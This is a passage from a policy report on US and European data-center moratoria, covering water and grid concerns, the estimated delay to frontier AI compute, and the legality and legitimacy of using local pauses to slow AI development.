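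Even then, a ban on all data centers goes further than the shortage requires, since a dry-cooled site needs very little water. Google switched to air cooling for a planned site in Uruguay after a severe drought and public opposition. Dry cooling does add to electricity demand on hot days. A limit on peak-day water use would protect the supply and let the developer decide whether to build. Concerns about water therefore support charging developers in many places and refusing large allocations in some, but they rarely support pausing every data center.

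### What grid operators have warned about

In Ireland, the main warning was that power plants could not meet peak demand. AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans* reports that the government and grid operator responded by arranging emergency gas generators at an estimated cost of €1 billion. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) still lists network capacity, system stability and security of supply among the Irish grid's challenges.

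PJM recently fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability target, its first shortfall ever, according to *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?* on the energy blog computeheatrate. The target includes a reserve for extreme weather and broken power plants, so missing it raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't mean one will happen. PJM attributes most of the growth in its forecast peak demand to data centers. In the highest scenario that Kay and colleagues modeled for the years to 2028, US power plants could not meet demand in a significant number of hours.

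None of these warnings describes a blackout that data centers have already caused. The harm so far has mostly been the cost of avoiding one, partly because operators acted early. It would be a mistake to wait for a blackout before believing the warnings.

Reliability is the best argument for a pause because a substation or power plant takes years to build, no matter who pays for it. But the pause should apply to grid connections in places that lack capacity, and it can exempt sites that bring their own generation or agree to cut demand at peak times. A county zoning board usually can't judge whether the regional grid has enough power, and a countywide moratorium would also block sites that the grid could easily serve.

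### Why missing data keeps the argument going

In *Beyond PUE*, Sultana and Ahmed (2026) designed an audit that scores data centers on energy efficiency, water, carbon, permit compliance and local disclosure. It also grades the evidence behind each score, from no public data to meter readings that an independent auditor can see directly. They tried it on three Illinois projects, using only public information.

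| Project | What is public about its water use | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Project Cardinal, Yorkville | Several forecasts, and penalties for using more than 71,400 gallons in a day | The limit, but not actual use |
| Meta, DeKalb | A cap of 200,000 gallons a day, with a city meter | Compliance with the cap, but not the meter readings |
| CyrusOne, Sangamon County | A plan for closed-loop cooling | Almost nothing, since no cap or meter is public yet |

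The audit could not be completed for any of the projects, even though they were chosen for their unusually large public records. Audits of most other data centers would probably be even less complete.

The developer of the Yorkville project first expected to use 500,000 gallons of water a day, then 310,000, then 350,000. By July 2026, with an air-cooled design, the forecast was 42,500. Neither the residents who opposed the project because of the first forecast nor anyone who later said it would use little water was misinformed. CyrusOne's promise of closed-loop cooling is even weaker evidence of how much water a site will use, since closed-loop sites can still use a lot.

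Electricity data have similar gaps. Kay and colleagues found reported power capacities for only about 67% of US data centers and actual usage for none. They had to estimate the missing capacities and try several assumptions about usage, so their estimate of the national price increase in late 2025 ranges from $0.50 to $2.00 per MWh. Critics and the industry can each cite the end of such a range that suits them, and nobody outside the companies can show which is closer.

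Companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing each site's peak electricity and water use, but they have little reason to do so if the numbers might lead to a denied permit. An Illinois bill that would have required quarterly water reports from large data centers failed in 2026. Sultana and Ahmed suggest that local governments make independent audits a condition of the permit. A county has to set that condition before it approves a project, while the developer still needs the permit. This is a good reason to pause approvals for a few months while the county writes the rule, but not to continue the pause afterward.

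## How much frontier compute the restrictions hold back

Local restrictions have probably set frontier AI computing back by only a few weeks so far. National estimates of blocked data centers suggest a much larger effect, though they mostly count projects that developers had announced but not begun to build. Shortages of power and equipment also cause many delays, and the companies behind the largest AI sites can often get computing power elsewhere.

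### What the national estimates count

Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* reports that projects worth at least $156 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025 amid local opposition, moratoria and lawsuits, but it also gives the total as $152 billion. Fortune (2026) counts at least 48 of these projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

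These totals are in dollars, so they need converting. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion for about 1.1 GW, or roughly $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 2025 total would buy

$156 billion ÷ $32 billion per GW = about 4.9 GW.

The dollar total for delayed and refused projects would buy considerably more compute if developers left the computers out of the values they announced. A bigger problem is that the total counts a project delayed a few months the same as one that a council refused. A local vote against a project also may not stop it. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later.

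*US Industrials & Tech* (Dillard, Leslie and colleagues, 2026), from the investment research firm Bernstein, put "stranded" data center capacity at 32 GW in April 2026, or 11% of all planned capacity in North America, and attributed the increase to local opposition. By June it had reached 38 GW, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026). The article calls this 2.5 times the operating US fleet, which it puts at 15 GW. But S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid supplied about 64.4 GW to US data centers in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines, which would make the stranded capacity about 60% of the fleet.

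Developers also plan far more than they can build soon. According to a Chinese-language summary of Bernstein's April report, the 295 GW then planned would take ten years to build at the recent pace. If developers permanently lost 11% of that capacity, they would run out of projects about a year earlier but could still build as much next year. While stranded capacity rose from 0.9 to 32 GW over 12 months, capacity under construction rose from 21 to 59 GW.

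The research firm Sightline Climate counts late projects, whatever the cause. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, expected 30 to 50% of the capacity announced for 2026 not to be ready by the end of the year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, but that Sightline's database had only nine cancellations.

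Sightline expected about 12 GW of data center capacity to open in the United States in 2026 but found only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers by satellite and through permit filings, dispute this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that companies rent.

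SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to attack free ones, and outsiders can't check its data. But construction figures from another firm also show growth. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports a record 7.5 GW under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up 25% in a year. A week after New York's order, BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW (*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). The forecast is weaker evidence than the construction figures, because BloombergNEF raised it mainly in response to developers announcing another 101 GW.

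### Separating opposition from shortages

Shortages probably threaten more capacity than opposition does. The Tribune's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027* reports a July 2026 Bernstein estimate that 35 to 40% of announced capacity worldwide was at risk of delay or cancellation, mainly because of grid connections, transformers and liquid-cooling equipment. This is well above the 11% it calls stranded in North America, although the two figures cover different areas and may overlap. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) also attributes the delays expected in 2026 to a lack of electrical equipment, much of which builders import from China.

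Moratoria mostly affect early-stage projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that none of four Indiana counties with moratoria had a data center, and that their model included only early-stage projects there. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, had less than 5 MW planned. The usual exemptions protect developers that already have permits, and developers without permits were less likely to build anyway.

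Opposition can still stop or delay a large project without a moratorium. In July 2026 the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project near a Virginia battlefield after years of protests and lawsuits, as S&P Global reports. OpenAI's planned Stargate site in New Mexico is a clearer case for frontier AI. Its developers wanted to generate power on site from gas, and this is what happened:

- They applied for permits for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State reviewers found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.
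- The state received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle, which is developing the site for OpenAI, withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit less but still need gas.
- The state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route in May.

Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect its first power in 2029, while Epoch AI's November list gives an earlier date, with completion in 2028. Local opponents slowed each step, but the pipeline would have needed approval without any objections, so opposition accounts for only part of the delay.

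The SemiAnalysis figures also date from June 2026, before the orders in New York and Texas, the November ballot measures and Loudoun County's pause. Other serious projects may have run into restrictions since then.

### Where the largest AI sites are

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers whose computers can draw a combined 15.7 GW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), became the largest in late November 2026, when it passed the New Carlisle data center.

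The table lists the five largest sites today and the five largest by planned size, according to Epoch AI. A dash means a site is outside the top five on that measure.

| Site | Power now | Planned power | Known restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | 135-day pause on approvals in Memphis |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | Pauses and a ban in other Indiana counties |
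| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | – | Texas grid audit, which lets construction continue |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | – | Bans in other parts of Ohio |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | – | Many local moratoria in Georgia, but unclear whether any applies |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW (2028) | None known |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 MW (2028) | Permit and pipeline delays |
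| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | – | 1,632 MW (2028) | None known |

Some of these sites may face local restrictions that the table leaves out. Colossus 2 and Abilene are clearly in places with a restriction, and both are still running. Together they account for 47% of the power of the five largest sites.

Texas matters most because it has 15 of the 99 sites, more than any other state. BloombergNEF estimates that the audit there could delay 49.8 GW, but that figure covers every kind of data center, and the audit may end within weeks.

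### Memphis: a pause after the cluster was built

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in a converted warehouse in the summer of 2024. It had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware, and that doubled by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. State representative Justin Pearson, who lives three miles away, wrote that the site now needs more than 300 MW and millions of gallons of drinking water, as Word In Black (2026) reports. The company then built the much larger Colossus 2.

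The Memphis city council took up a moratorium only in August 2026. Its sponsor, JB Smiley Jr., proposed it after learning on social media that the company was already building a fourth data center (Wittenberg, 2026, *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*). The proposal exempted the company's existing sites. The local chamber of commerce, which had helped bring Musk to Memphis, urged the council to reject it, but all thirteen members supported it in the first of three required votes.

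Support had fallen by October. A council meeting early that month led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight (Gainor and Reiss, 2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*). On 20 October the 18-month pause failed in a 6–6 tie. The council instead halted approvals for 135 days (West Kentucky Star, *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*). If the 135 days began with the vote, the halt will end in early March 2027.

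The city also has a financial interest in the sites. It has agreed to spend 25% of the tax revenue from Colossus on communities within five miles, and it plans to put $3.3 million from the 2026 fiscal year into nine projects there.

The pause has had no visible effect on the company's computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's power rose from 946 to 1,246 MW during November, while the pause was in force. Some of the increase could be a correction, since about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The company is also expanding in Mississippi, less than a mile from Memphis, according to The Daily Memphian's *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business*.

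A pause in early 2024 might have mattered more, because xAI would have had to find another empty building with enough power nearby. But few residents had a reason to ask for a pause before xAI's first site opened. AI companies can build so quickly that a city may have one of the world's largest computing clusters before its council first votes on a pause.

### Ways around a restriction

**Building elsewhere.** Large companies hold land in several places so they can switch sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a council votes on it, so opponents in other counties can't point to a rejection. Some blocked sites therefore never appear in the national counts, but the projects often go ahead elsewhere. Projects can also move abroad. Johor, Malaysia, where the data center industry grew after Singapore paused new data centers, now has a 473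 MW site that is among the largest Epoch AI tracks.

Dillard and colleagues find that only 4% of operating data center capacity uses on-site power, compared with 22% of capacity under construction and 39% of planned capacity. Sites with their own power take about 18 months on average to come online, but gas plants still need air permits and fuel, and these requirements stalled the New Mexico project.

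**Renting capacity that already exists.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic a large amount of compute without requiring it to ask any council for a permit. Such deals don't add to the world's supply, and there is little empty space to rent. CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant and that customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction. A frontier developer therefore usually has to outbid another customer or take over a competitor's site, which it can afford to do. There is still a lot of compute for the largest developers to buy, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

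**Moving chips from users to training.** The same chips can often both serve users and train models. A developer short of compute could limit free users or raise prices, then use the freed chips to train its next model. It would lose sales, which are growing fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The lost sales make moving chips more attractive for a few weeks of training than permanently.

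A company can increase a site's computing without using more electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single AI site doubles every 10 months, while the record for computing doubles every seven. Power therefore grows about 2.3 times a year and computing about 3.3 times, so computing per megawatt at the record sites grows by roughly 40% a year. A cap on a site's power would slow the growth of its computing but not stop it.

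### From lost capacity to lost time

When capacity is growing quickly, a large loss can mean a short delay. Suppose frontier capacity grows by a factor *g* each year and a restriction removes a share *f* of it. What remains is 1 − *f* of the original trend. The delay *d*, in years, is how long growth takes to make up the difference:

(1 − f) × g^d = 1

d = −ln(1 − f) ÷ ln(g)

If capacity triples every year and a restriction removes 20% of it, the delay is

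−ln(0.8) ÷ ln(3) = 0.223 ÷ 1.099 = 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months.

Estimates of *g* depend on the quantity measured. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total capacity tripled in 2025, OpenAI's own compute has roughly quadrupled each year, and the compute used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table's row for 1.5 shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

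| Yearly growth (g) | Delay if 5% is lost | Delay if 20% is lost | Delay if 50% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 months | 6.6 months | 20.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 0.7 months | 2.9 months | 9.1 months |
| 3 times | 0.6 months | 2.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 5 times | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |

*f* is hard to estimate. If frontier developers permanently lost 11% of their capacity, which is Bernstein's figure for the stranded share, the delay would be about 1.3 months with *g* at 3. That is probably too high, since stranded projects tend to be at an early stage and some will move. SemiAnalysis's forecast changed by less than 5% for all reasons combined, which implies a delay of under three weeks. That could be too low if the forecast already allowed for opposition.

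A single company can lose more. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration, which would mean capacity growing 2.5 times a year. Including cooling, the New Mexico site would draw about 2.1 GW, or 17.5% of the 12 GW. If OpenAI was counting on having the whole site by the end of 2027 and found no replacement, its total capacity would fall about two and a half months behind schedule, even if the site itself opened a year or two late.

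The share *f* refers to all capacity, not just new construction. If capacity triples in a year, two-thirds of the year-end total is new. A pause that blocked 20% of that year's construction would therefore reduce the total by about 13%, equivalent to a delay of 1.6 months. The loss would shrink further if the blocked sites eventually opened.

The formula assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate, but Epoch AI expects frontier growth to slow within a few years unless the whole industry speeds up. If OpenAI and Anthropic's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total, they will use about 80% of the world's compute within five years and have little left to take from others. If their growth slows, the same restriction would cause a longer delay than the formula predicts, and if growth stopped, developers would never make up the lost compute.

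Restrictions could also lower the growth rate of capacity. If many states adopted permanent limits and annual growth fell from 3-fold to 2.5-fold, capacity would take 3.6 years instead of three to grow 27-fold. That delay of about seven months would keep getting longer, while the delay from a one-time pause would not. Permanent limits in many places therefore matter much more than the total number of moratoria.

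Finally, the effect of blocking a site depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If chips are scarce and there are enough buildings, a company can install its chips at another site and lose almost nothing. But a company with chips ready and no powered building for them loses computing time with every blocked site.

### Why a limit on megawatts misses its target

A power limit applies to all computing, and frontier AI is a minority of it. Bernstein estimates that about 70% of planned North American capacity is for AI, and the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If planned sites follow the same pattern, then of every 100 MW that a restriction blocks, fewer than

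100 MW × 0.70 × 0.50 = 35 MW

would have gone to those developers. Much of that would have served users instead of training models.

The effect on frontier AI may be even smaller, because frontier developers can outbid other customers for the remaining computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely causes of a roughly 30% increase in AI chip rental prices in 2026.

A higher threshold would exempt more ordinary data centers. New York's 50 MW limit covers many sites that will never train a frontier model, while a 500 MW limit would mostly affect very large AI sites. But it would not distinguish training from answering users' questions, and a developer might split a large project into several smaller sites to stay under the limit. Google and Meta also use AI chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI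 compute this way in mid-2025.

Officials also can't rely on the use a developer states in its permit application, because that use can change. Colossus 1 went from xAI to Anthropic but remained the same kind of building. Megawatts don't measure computing power very well either. By Epoch AI's estimates, Stargate Abilene has the computing power of about 1,240 H100 chips per megawatt, while New Carlisle has about 790. A limit on megawatts would treat the two sites alike even though Abilene does over 50% more computing with the same electricity.

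### Delayed compute and delayed capability

AI can improve faster than the hardware it runs on. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold. With 4.6 in the formula, losing 20% of capacity causes a delay of 1.8 months instead of 2.8. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task.

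Developers can also choose what to give up. If a company loses a tenth of its compute, it can cancel its least promising experiments and keep its main training run on schedule. Customers might see slower service or higher prices before the next model is delayed.

The delay in capability could sometimes be longer. Researchers find more efficient methods partly by running experiments, which need compute, so a lasting shortage could slow the improvements that would otherwise make up for it. A company that had designed a training run for one huge site might also have to wait for that site or redesign the run. Epoch AI expects companies to keep training new models even if their compute stops growing.

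## Whether a moratorium can lawfully serve another purpose

A county that wanted to slow frontier AI would have to use powers its state gave it for managing land. Courts seldom examine lawmakers' private motives, so a moratorium with a sound local reason can usually survive even if many of its supporters care more about AI. Moratoria with weak local reasons are more vulnerable, and several counties lost theirs in 2026.

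### Where local governments get the power

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. Towns and counties have only as much of this power as their state gives them. Every state lets local governments zone land, and in 1926 the Supreme Court told judges to accept a zoning decision if its merits are "fairly debatable". Bommarito explains in his survey of state law that courts give moratoria the same deference.

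About 31 states, including Virginia, apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which judges resolve doubts about a local government's powers against that government. Under the opposite principle, home rule, a local government can act unless the state forbids it. Many states mix the two. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule but townships do not.

At least 18 states have laws that expressly allow moratoria in some form, and some of these laws limit the reasons for adopting one. A Maine town may adopt a moratorium only to prevent a shortage of public facilities or because its existing rules are inadequate. New Hampshire requires unusual circumstances that affect a town's ability to provide adequate services. These laws fit a shortage of water or sewer capacity well, but not the danger of losing control of AI.

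Some states allow few or no local moratoria. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have held that local governments there have no power to adopt them. Loudoun County, Virginia, had publicly reached the same conclusion, but its board adopted a pause in November 2026. New Jersey bans moratoria with narrow exceptions, such as an imminent danger to health that a health professional has certified in writing.

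### Length, good faith and payment for property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking if it is severe enough. In a 2002 case about two building pauses at Lake Tahoe that together lasted about 32 months, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking. Judges must instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. They must also consider the property's value over its whole life, including the years after the pause.

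Suppose a site is worth $20 million to a developer, and a pause delays the project by 18 months. If the developer discounts future income by 8% a year, the site is now worth

$20 million ÷ 1.08^1.5 = about $17.8 million.

The loss is 11%, but a court that looked only at those 18 months would see a total loss. A developer who has already spent heavily has a stronger claim, so exempting projects under way also protects the county. The Court warned that pauses of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Montgomery County's 18-month pause and Prince George's County's two-year pause are long enough to draw that skepticism, though both are shorter than the Tahoe pauses.

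Governments must also act in good faith. Minnesota's supreme court held in 1976 that a moratorium is valid only if it is short and the town promptly carries out the study it promised. In many states, though not in Georgia, a moratorium may also be void if the council adopts it by simple resolution, because only an ordinance can suspend another ordinance.

### Data center cases in 2026

California allows an emergency moratorium only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. It can initially last up to 45 days, and extensions can bring the total to two years. Imperial County used this law against what would be the state's largest data center. The developer argued that community opposition was not such a threat, according to WilmerHale. In September a court struck down the moratorium because the county had too little evidence (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County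 judge rules on data center freeze*). The county is writing another moratorium.

The developer still can't build. A judge ordered the county to study the whole complex instead of each part separately (Dodd, 2026, *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*). An ordinary environmental review may therefore delay the project longer than the moratorium did.

For a small county, the threat of damages can matter more than the chance of losing in court. A developer sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million over its data center moratorium, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. Commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, before any court ruled. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026) describes it as apparently the first county moratorium in Texas. The developer later dropped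 the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

The state's attorney in Logan County, Illinois, declared a 12-month moratorium invalid. This let officials take up applications for a $5 billion data center, according to Olsen (2026) in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*. In North Carolina, a company is suing Chatham County over a planned 750 MW site. The company says it spent more than $11 million after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that it could build by right, which would give it vested rights.

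Developers have also lost in court. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, but the developer may sue again. In Hood County, Texas, two developers' projects remain under county review after a judge dismissed a suit seeking automatic approval (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). Texas counties can evidently still slow a project through ordinary review, even if they can't declare a moratorium.

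The known arguments in these cases are about authority, evidence and vested rights. No court appears to have considered whether a local pause was really about AI.

### How a pretext comes to light

A developer who claims that a moratorium is a pretext has to overcome the presumption that the government had a legitimate purpose. The best evidence is often what officials do after they adopt the pause. If they hire no experts and draft no rules, a court may conclude that they never meant to study the problem. Repeated extensions raise the same suspicion, and a federal appeals court warned in 1984 that a "temporary" label can be "but a ruse".

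The timing of a moratorium can also reveal officials' motives. If a county approves one data center and then adopts a moratorium as soon as another developer applies, the second developer may claim that the county singled it out.

A county that secretly wanted to slow AI would find its moratorium harder to defend the longer it lasted. Suppose it pauses data centers to study its water supply, and after nine months the study finds plenty of water. The county must then lift the pause or find another reason, and every extension without a new local problem is evidence of a pretext. It could avoid the appearance of pretext by citing AI openly, but then it would need a state law that lets it act on that ground.

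No county seems to have tried to use a data center moratorium to limit frontier AI. Bommarito sorted the concerns cited in 348 moratorium texts into 12 categories, none of which is AI risk. The most common were the environment (50%) and energy (49%). A quarter of the texts contain no findings, which leaves a court little to rely on if a developer alleges that the stated purpose is a pretext.

### California's halt on nuclear plants

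The closest Supreme Court precedent is about nuclear power. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted the state's law. The Court upheld the halt in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

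The Court first explained that Congress had left federal regulators in control of radiation safety and how companies build and run nuclear plants, while states decide whether they need more power, what kind of plant should supply it and where it may go. Because federal law occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, it would have preempted any state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns". Lawyers call this field preemption, and it can defeat a state law even when that law contradicts no particular federal rule.

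California therefore needed a different purpose, and it had an economic one. Without permanent disposal, used fuel would fill the storage pools at the plants and might force reactors to shut down, which made nuclear power a risky investment. A legislative committee's report at the time had called the waste problem "largely economic". The utilities replied that the law didn't mention costs and that it began as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that proposed a similar halt and openly cited harm to people and land. Voters had rejected Proposition 15, and the Court refused to hold that measure against the law.

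The Court gave two reasons for accepting California's stated purpose. First, looking for the true motive is often unsatisfactory, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. Second, the search would have been pointless in this case, since the state could have stopped every plant individually by refusing permission on economic grounds. If states were misusing that power, Congress could take it away.

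Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state could also halt nuclear construction over safety. In their view, Congress had reserved for the federal government decisions about how to build and run a plant safely, but not the decision whether to allow one. Otherwise, they reasoned, a state would have to choose its energy sources while ignoring the dangers of one of them.

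### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

Virginia paused uranium mining for one year in 1982. The next year it extended the pause until the legislature created a permit system, which the legislature never did. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit eventually sued. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states but regulates the radiation hazards of milling the ore and storing the waste. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining to prevent those later steps.

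The U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) upheld the ban by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. The justices disagreed about motive in the three opinions, which FindLaw reproduces:

- Neil Gorsuch, with two others, wrote that preemption should generally depend on what a state did, not why. If judges searched for motives, lawmakers would hide their reasons, and courts might uphold one law and strike down an identical one.
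- Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with two others, upheld the ban because Congress had left mining to the states. She thought Gorsuch's warning about motive went too far and said that asking about purpose may sometimes be appropriate.
- John Roberts, with two others, dissented. He argued that states may not use one power with the purpose and effect of regulating a field that federal law reserves. Otherwise a state could evade federal law unless it was "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose".

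Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted*, concludes that the role of legislative purpose remains unsettled. Six of the nine justices, including the dissenters, left room for judges to consider it in some cases.

Roberts also cited a 2004 appeals court ruling against a state that had tried to block a nuclear facility by restricting its police, fire and garbage services. Refusing water to a data center in order to stop AI would be a similar tactic.

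### Applying the cases to data centers

A data center pause that some people support for AI safety reasons closely resembles California's halt. States and counties have traditional authority over land use, the local concerns can be genuine, and some supporters, such as the residents who held signs against AI at Montgomery County's vote, have another aim. Under *Pacific Gas*, those supporters' motives would not invalidate the law.

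The analogy fails because Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. If federal law doesn't reserve AI safety to the federal government, a state doesn't need a purpose other than safety. A state legislature could probably say openly that it was pausing data centers because of AI without triggering field preemption. Federal preemption therefore gives states little reason to hide such a motive today. A county has more reason to hide one, because its state may not have given it the power to act on AI risk.

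Congress could change this, and the details would matter.

| Federal law | Pause over water or the grid | Pause over AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reserved (the position now) | Valid if state law allows it | No field preemption, but a county may lack the power |
| AI safety reserved, siting left to states | Likely to survive, as in *Pacific Gas* | At serious risk, though the justices' approaches differ |
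| Local limits on data centers overridden | Preempted | Preempted |

*Virginia Uranium* would matter most in the middle row. Building a data center comes before training a model, much as mining comes before milling. Gorsuch's approach would probably protect a ban on construction whatever its motive, and Ginsburg's would protect it if Congress had left construction to the states. Under Roberts's approach, the ban would fail if its purpose and effect were to regulate AI safety. Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, who dissented, have since left the Court, so the vote could be different now.

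The *Pacific Gas* argument that motive was irrelevant also applies better to counties that can refuse data centers one by one, as California could refuse nuclear plants. Loudoun and Prince William have this power, but a county where developers may build by right does not.

WilmerHale expects developers to bring federal challenges besides preemption, including claims under the First Amendment and the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. An openly stated AI purpose might help those developers, because a county that said it wanted to limit computing nationwide, rather than protect its own water supply, would be admitting to effects far beyond its borders.

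### Threats from Washington and the state capitals

The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence asks Congress to override state AI laws and calls for faster construction of AI infrastructure. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that a December 2025 executive order exempts data center laws from the override it proposes. But the order also tells agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that this part has no exemption for data centers. A moratorium that cites AI safety is much easier to call an AI law than one that cites only water and noise, so a state could lose federal money by admitting that AI safety is its reason.

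Developers may also invoke the Federal Power Act, according to WilmerHale, because federal regulators have broad authority over electricity transmitted between states. Such a claim would fit a refused grid connection better than a zoning pause. It would also be less useful in Texas, because ERCOT's grid is mostly outside that federal authority.

State legislatures are a more immediate threat to counties. In 2025 West Virginia barred local governments from limiting data centers that the state has certified. The law exempts those projects from local zoning, noise rules and building permits, and sets no comprehensive state standards in their place. Legislators cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. By late 2025, after local protests, some legislators were planning a bill to restore local control.

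Bommarito found no state besides West Virginia that had overridden local limits on data centers by April 2026, but states have done so for other industries. At least five states limit local rules on cryptocurrency mining, and Illinois bans local moratoria on commercial solar and wind projects in farming and industrial areas. The Regulatory Review reports that some states are also making local governments process permits faster and restricting the grounds for rejecting them. Laws like West Virginia's block a county's moratorium whether the county is really concerned about water or is using water as a pretext.

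Opponents of data centers want laws that protect local authority. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* proposes that any federal moratorium include a clause letting states and towns set stricter rules and barring federal agencies from overriding local reviews of land use, water and utilities. The moratorium laws in states such as Maine and North Carolina already give local governments some security, because a town that follows the required steps doesn't have to prove it has the power to pause building.

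### Ireland and the Netherlands

Irish and Dutch officials have less freedom to act for an unstated purpose, because the laws that grant their powers also specify what those powers are for. Amsterdam had to defend its ban as a way to save land, and the Irish High Court case is partly about how far the energy regulator must serve climate goals. AI safety would be much harder to fit within the powers of either the city or the regulator.

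The European Union also regulates the safety of AI models, through the AI Act. An Irish or Dutch authority that restricted data centers for AI safety could therefore face the objection, which California avoided, that a higher level of government already regulates the subject.

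## Whether using these limits to slow frontier AI would be legitimate and wise

A court may uphold a moratorium without asking what its supporters privately wanted, but the people who live under it can still ask. Whether they have reason to accept it depends on who made the decision, what procedure they followed, whether the stated reasons were the real ones, and whether the moratorium does what its supporters promised. A local moratorium with a local purpose can pass all four tests, but the same moratorium does much worse on them when it is used to slow frontier AI.

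### Who decides, and by what procedure

A county has a strong claim to decide how companies use its land and water, since its residents live with the consequences and can vote out the officials. But its claim to set the pace of AI is weak, because nearly everyone a delay would help or harm lives elsewhere and can't vote there.

Supporters can reply that a county that turns down a data center only declines to host it, and that AI companies didn't ask for a national vote before they started building. This defends a single refusal well, but it works less well for a campaign that organizes refusals in hundreds of counties to slow AI, because that campaign would be making national policy without a national vote.

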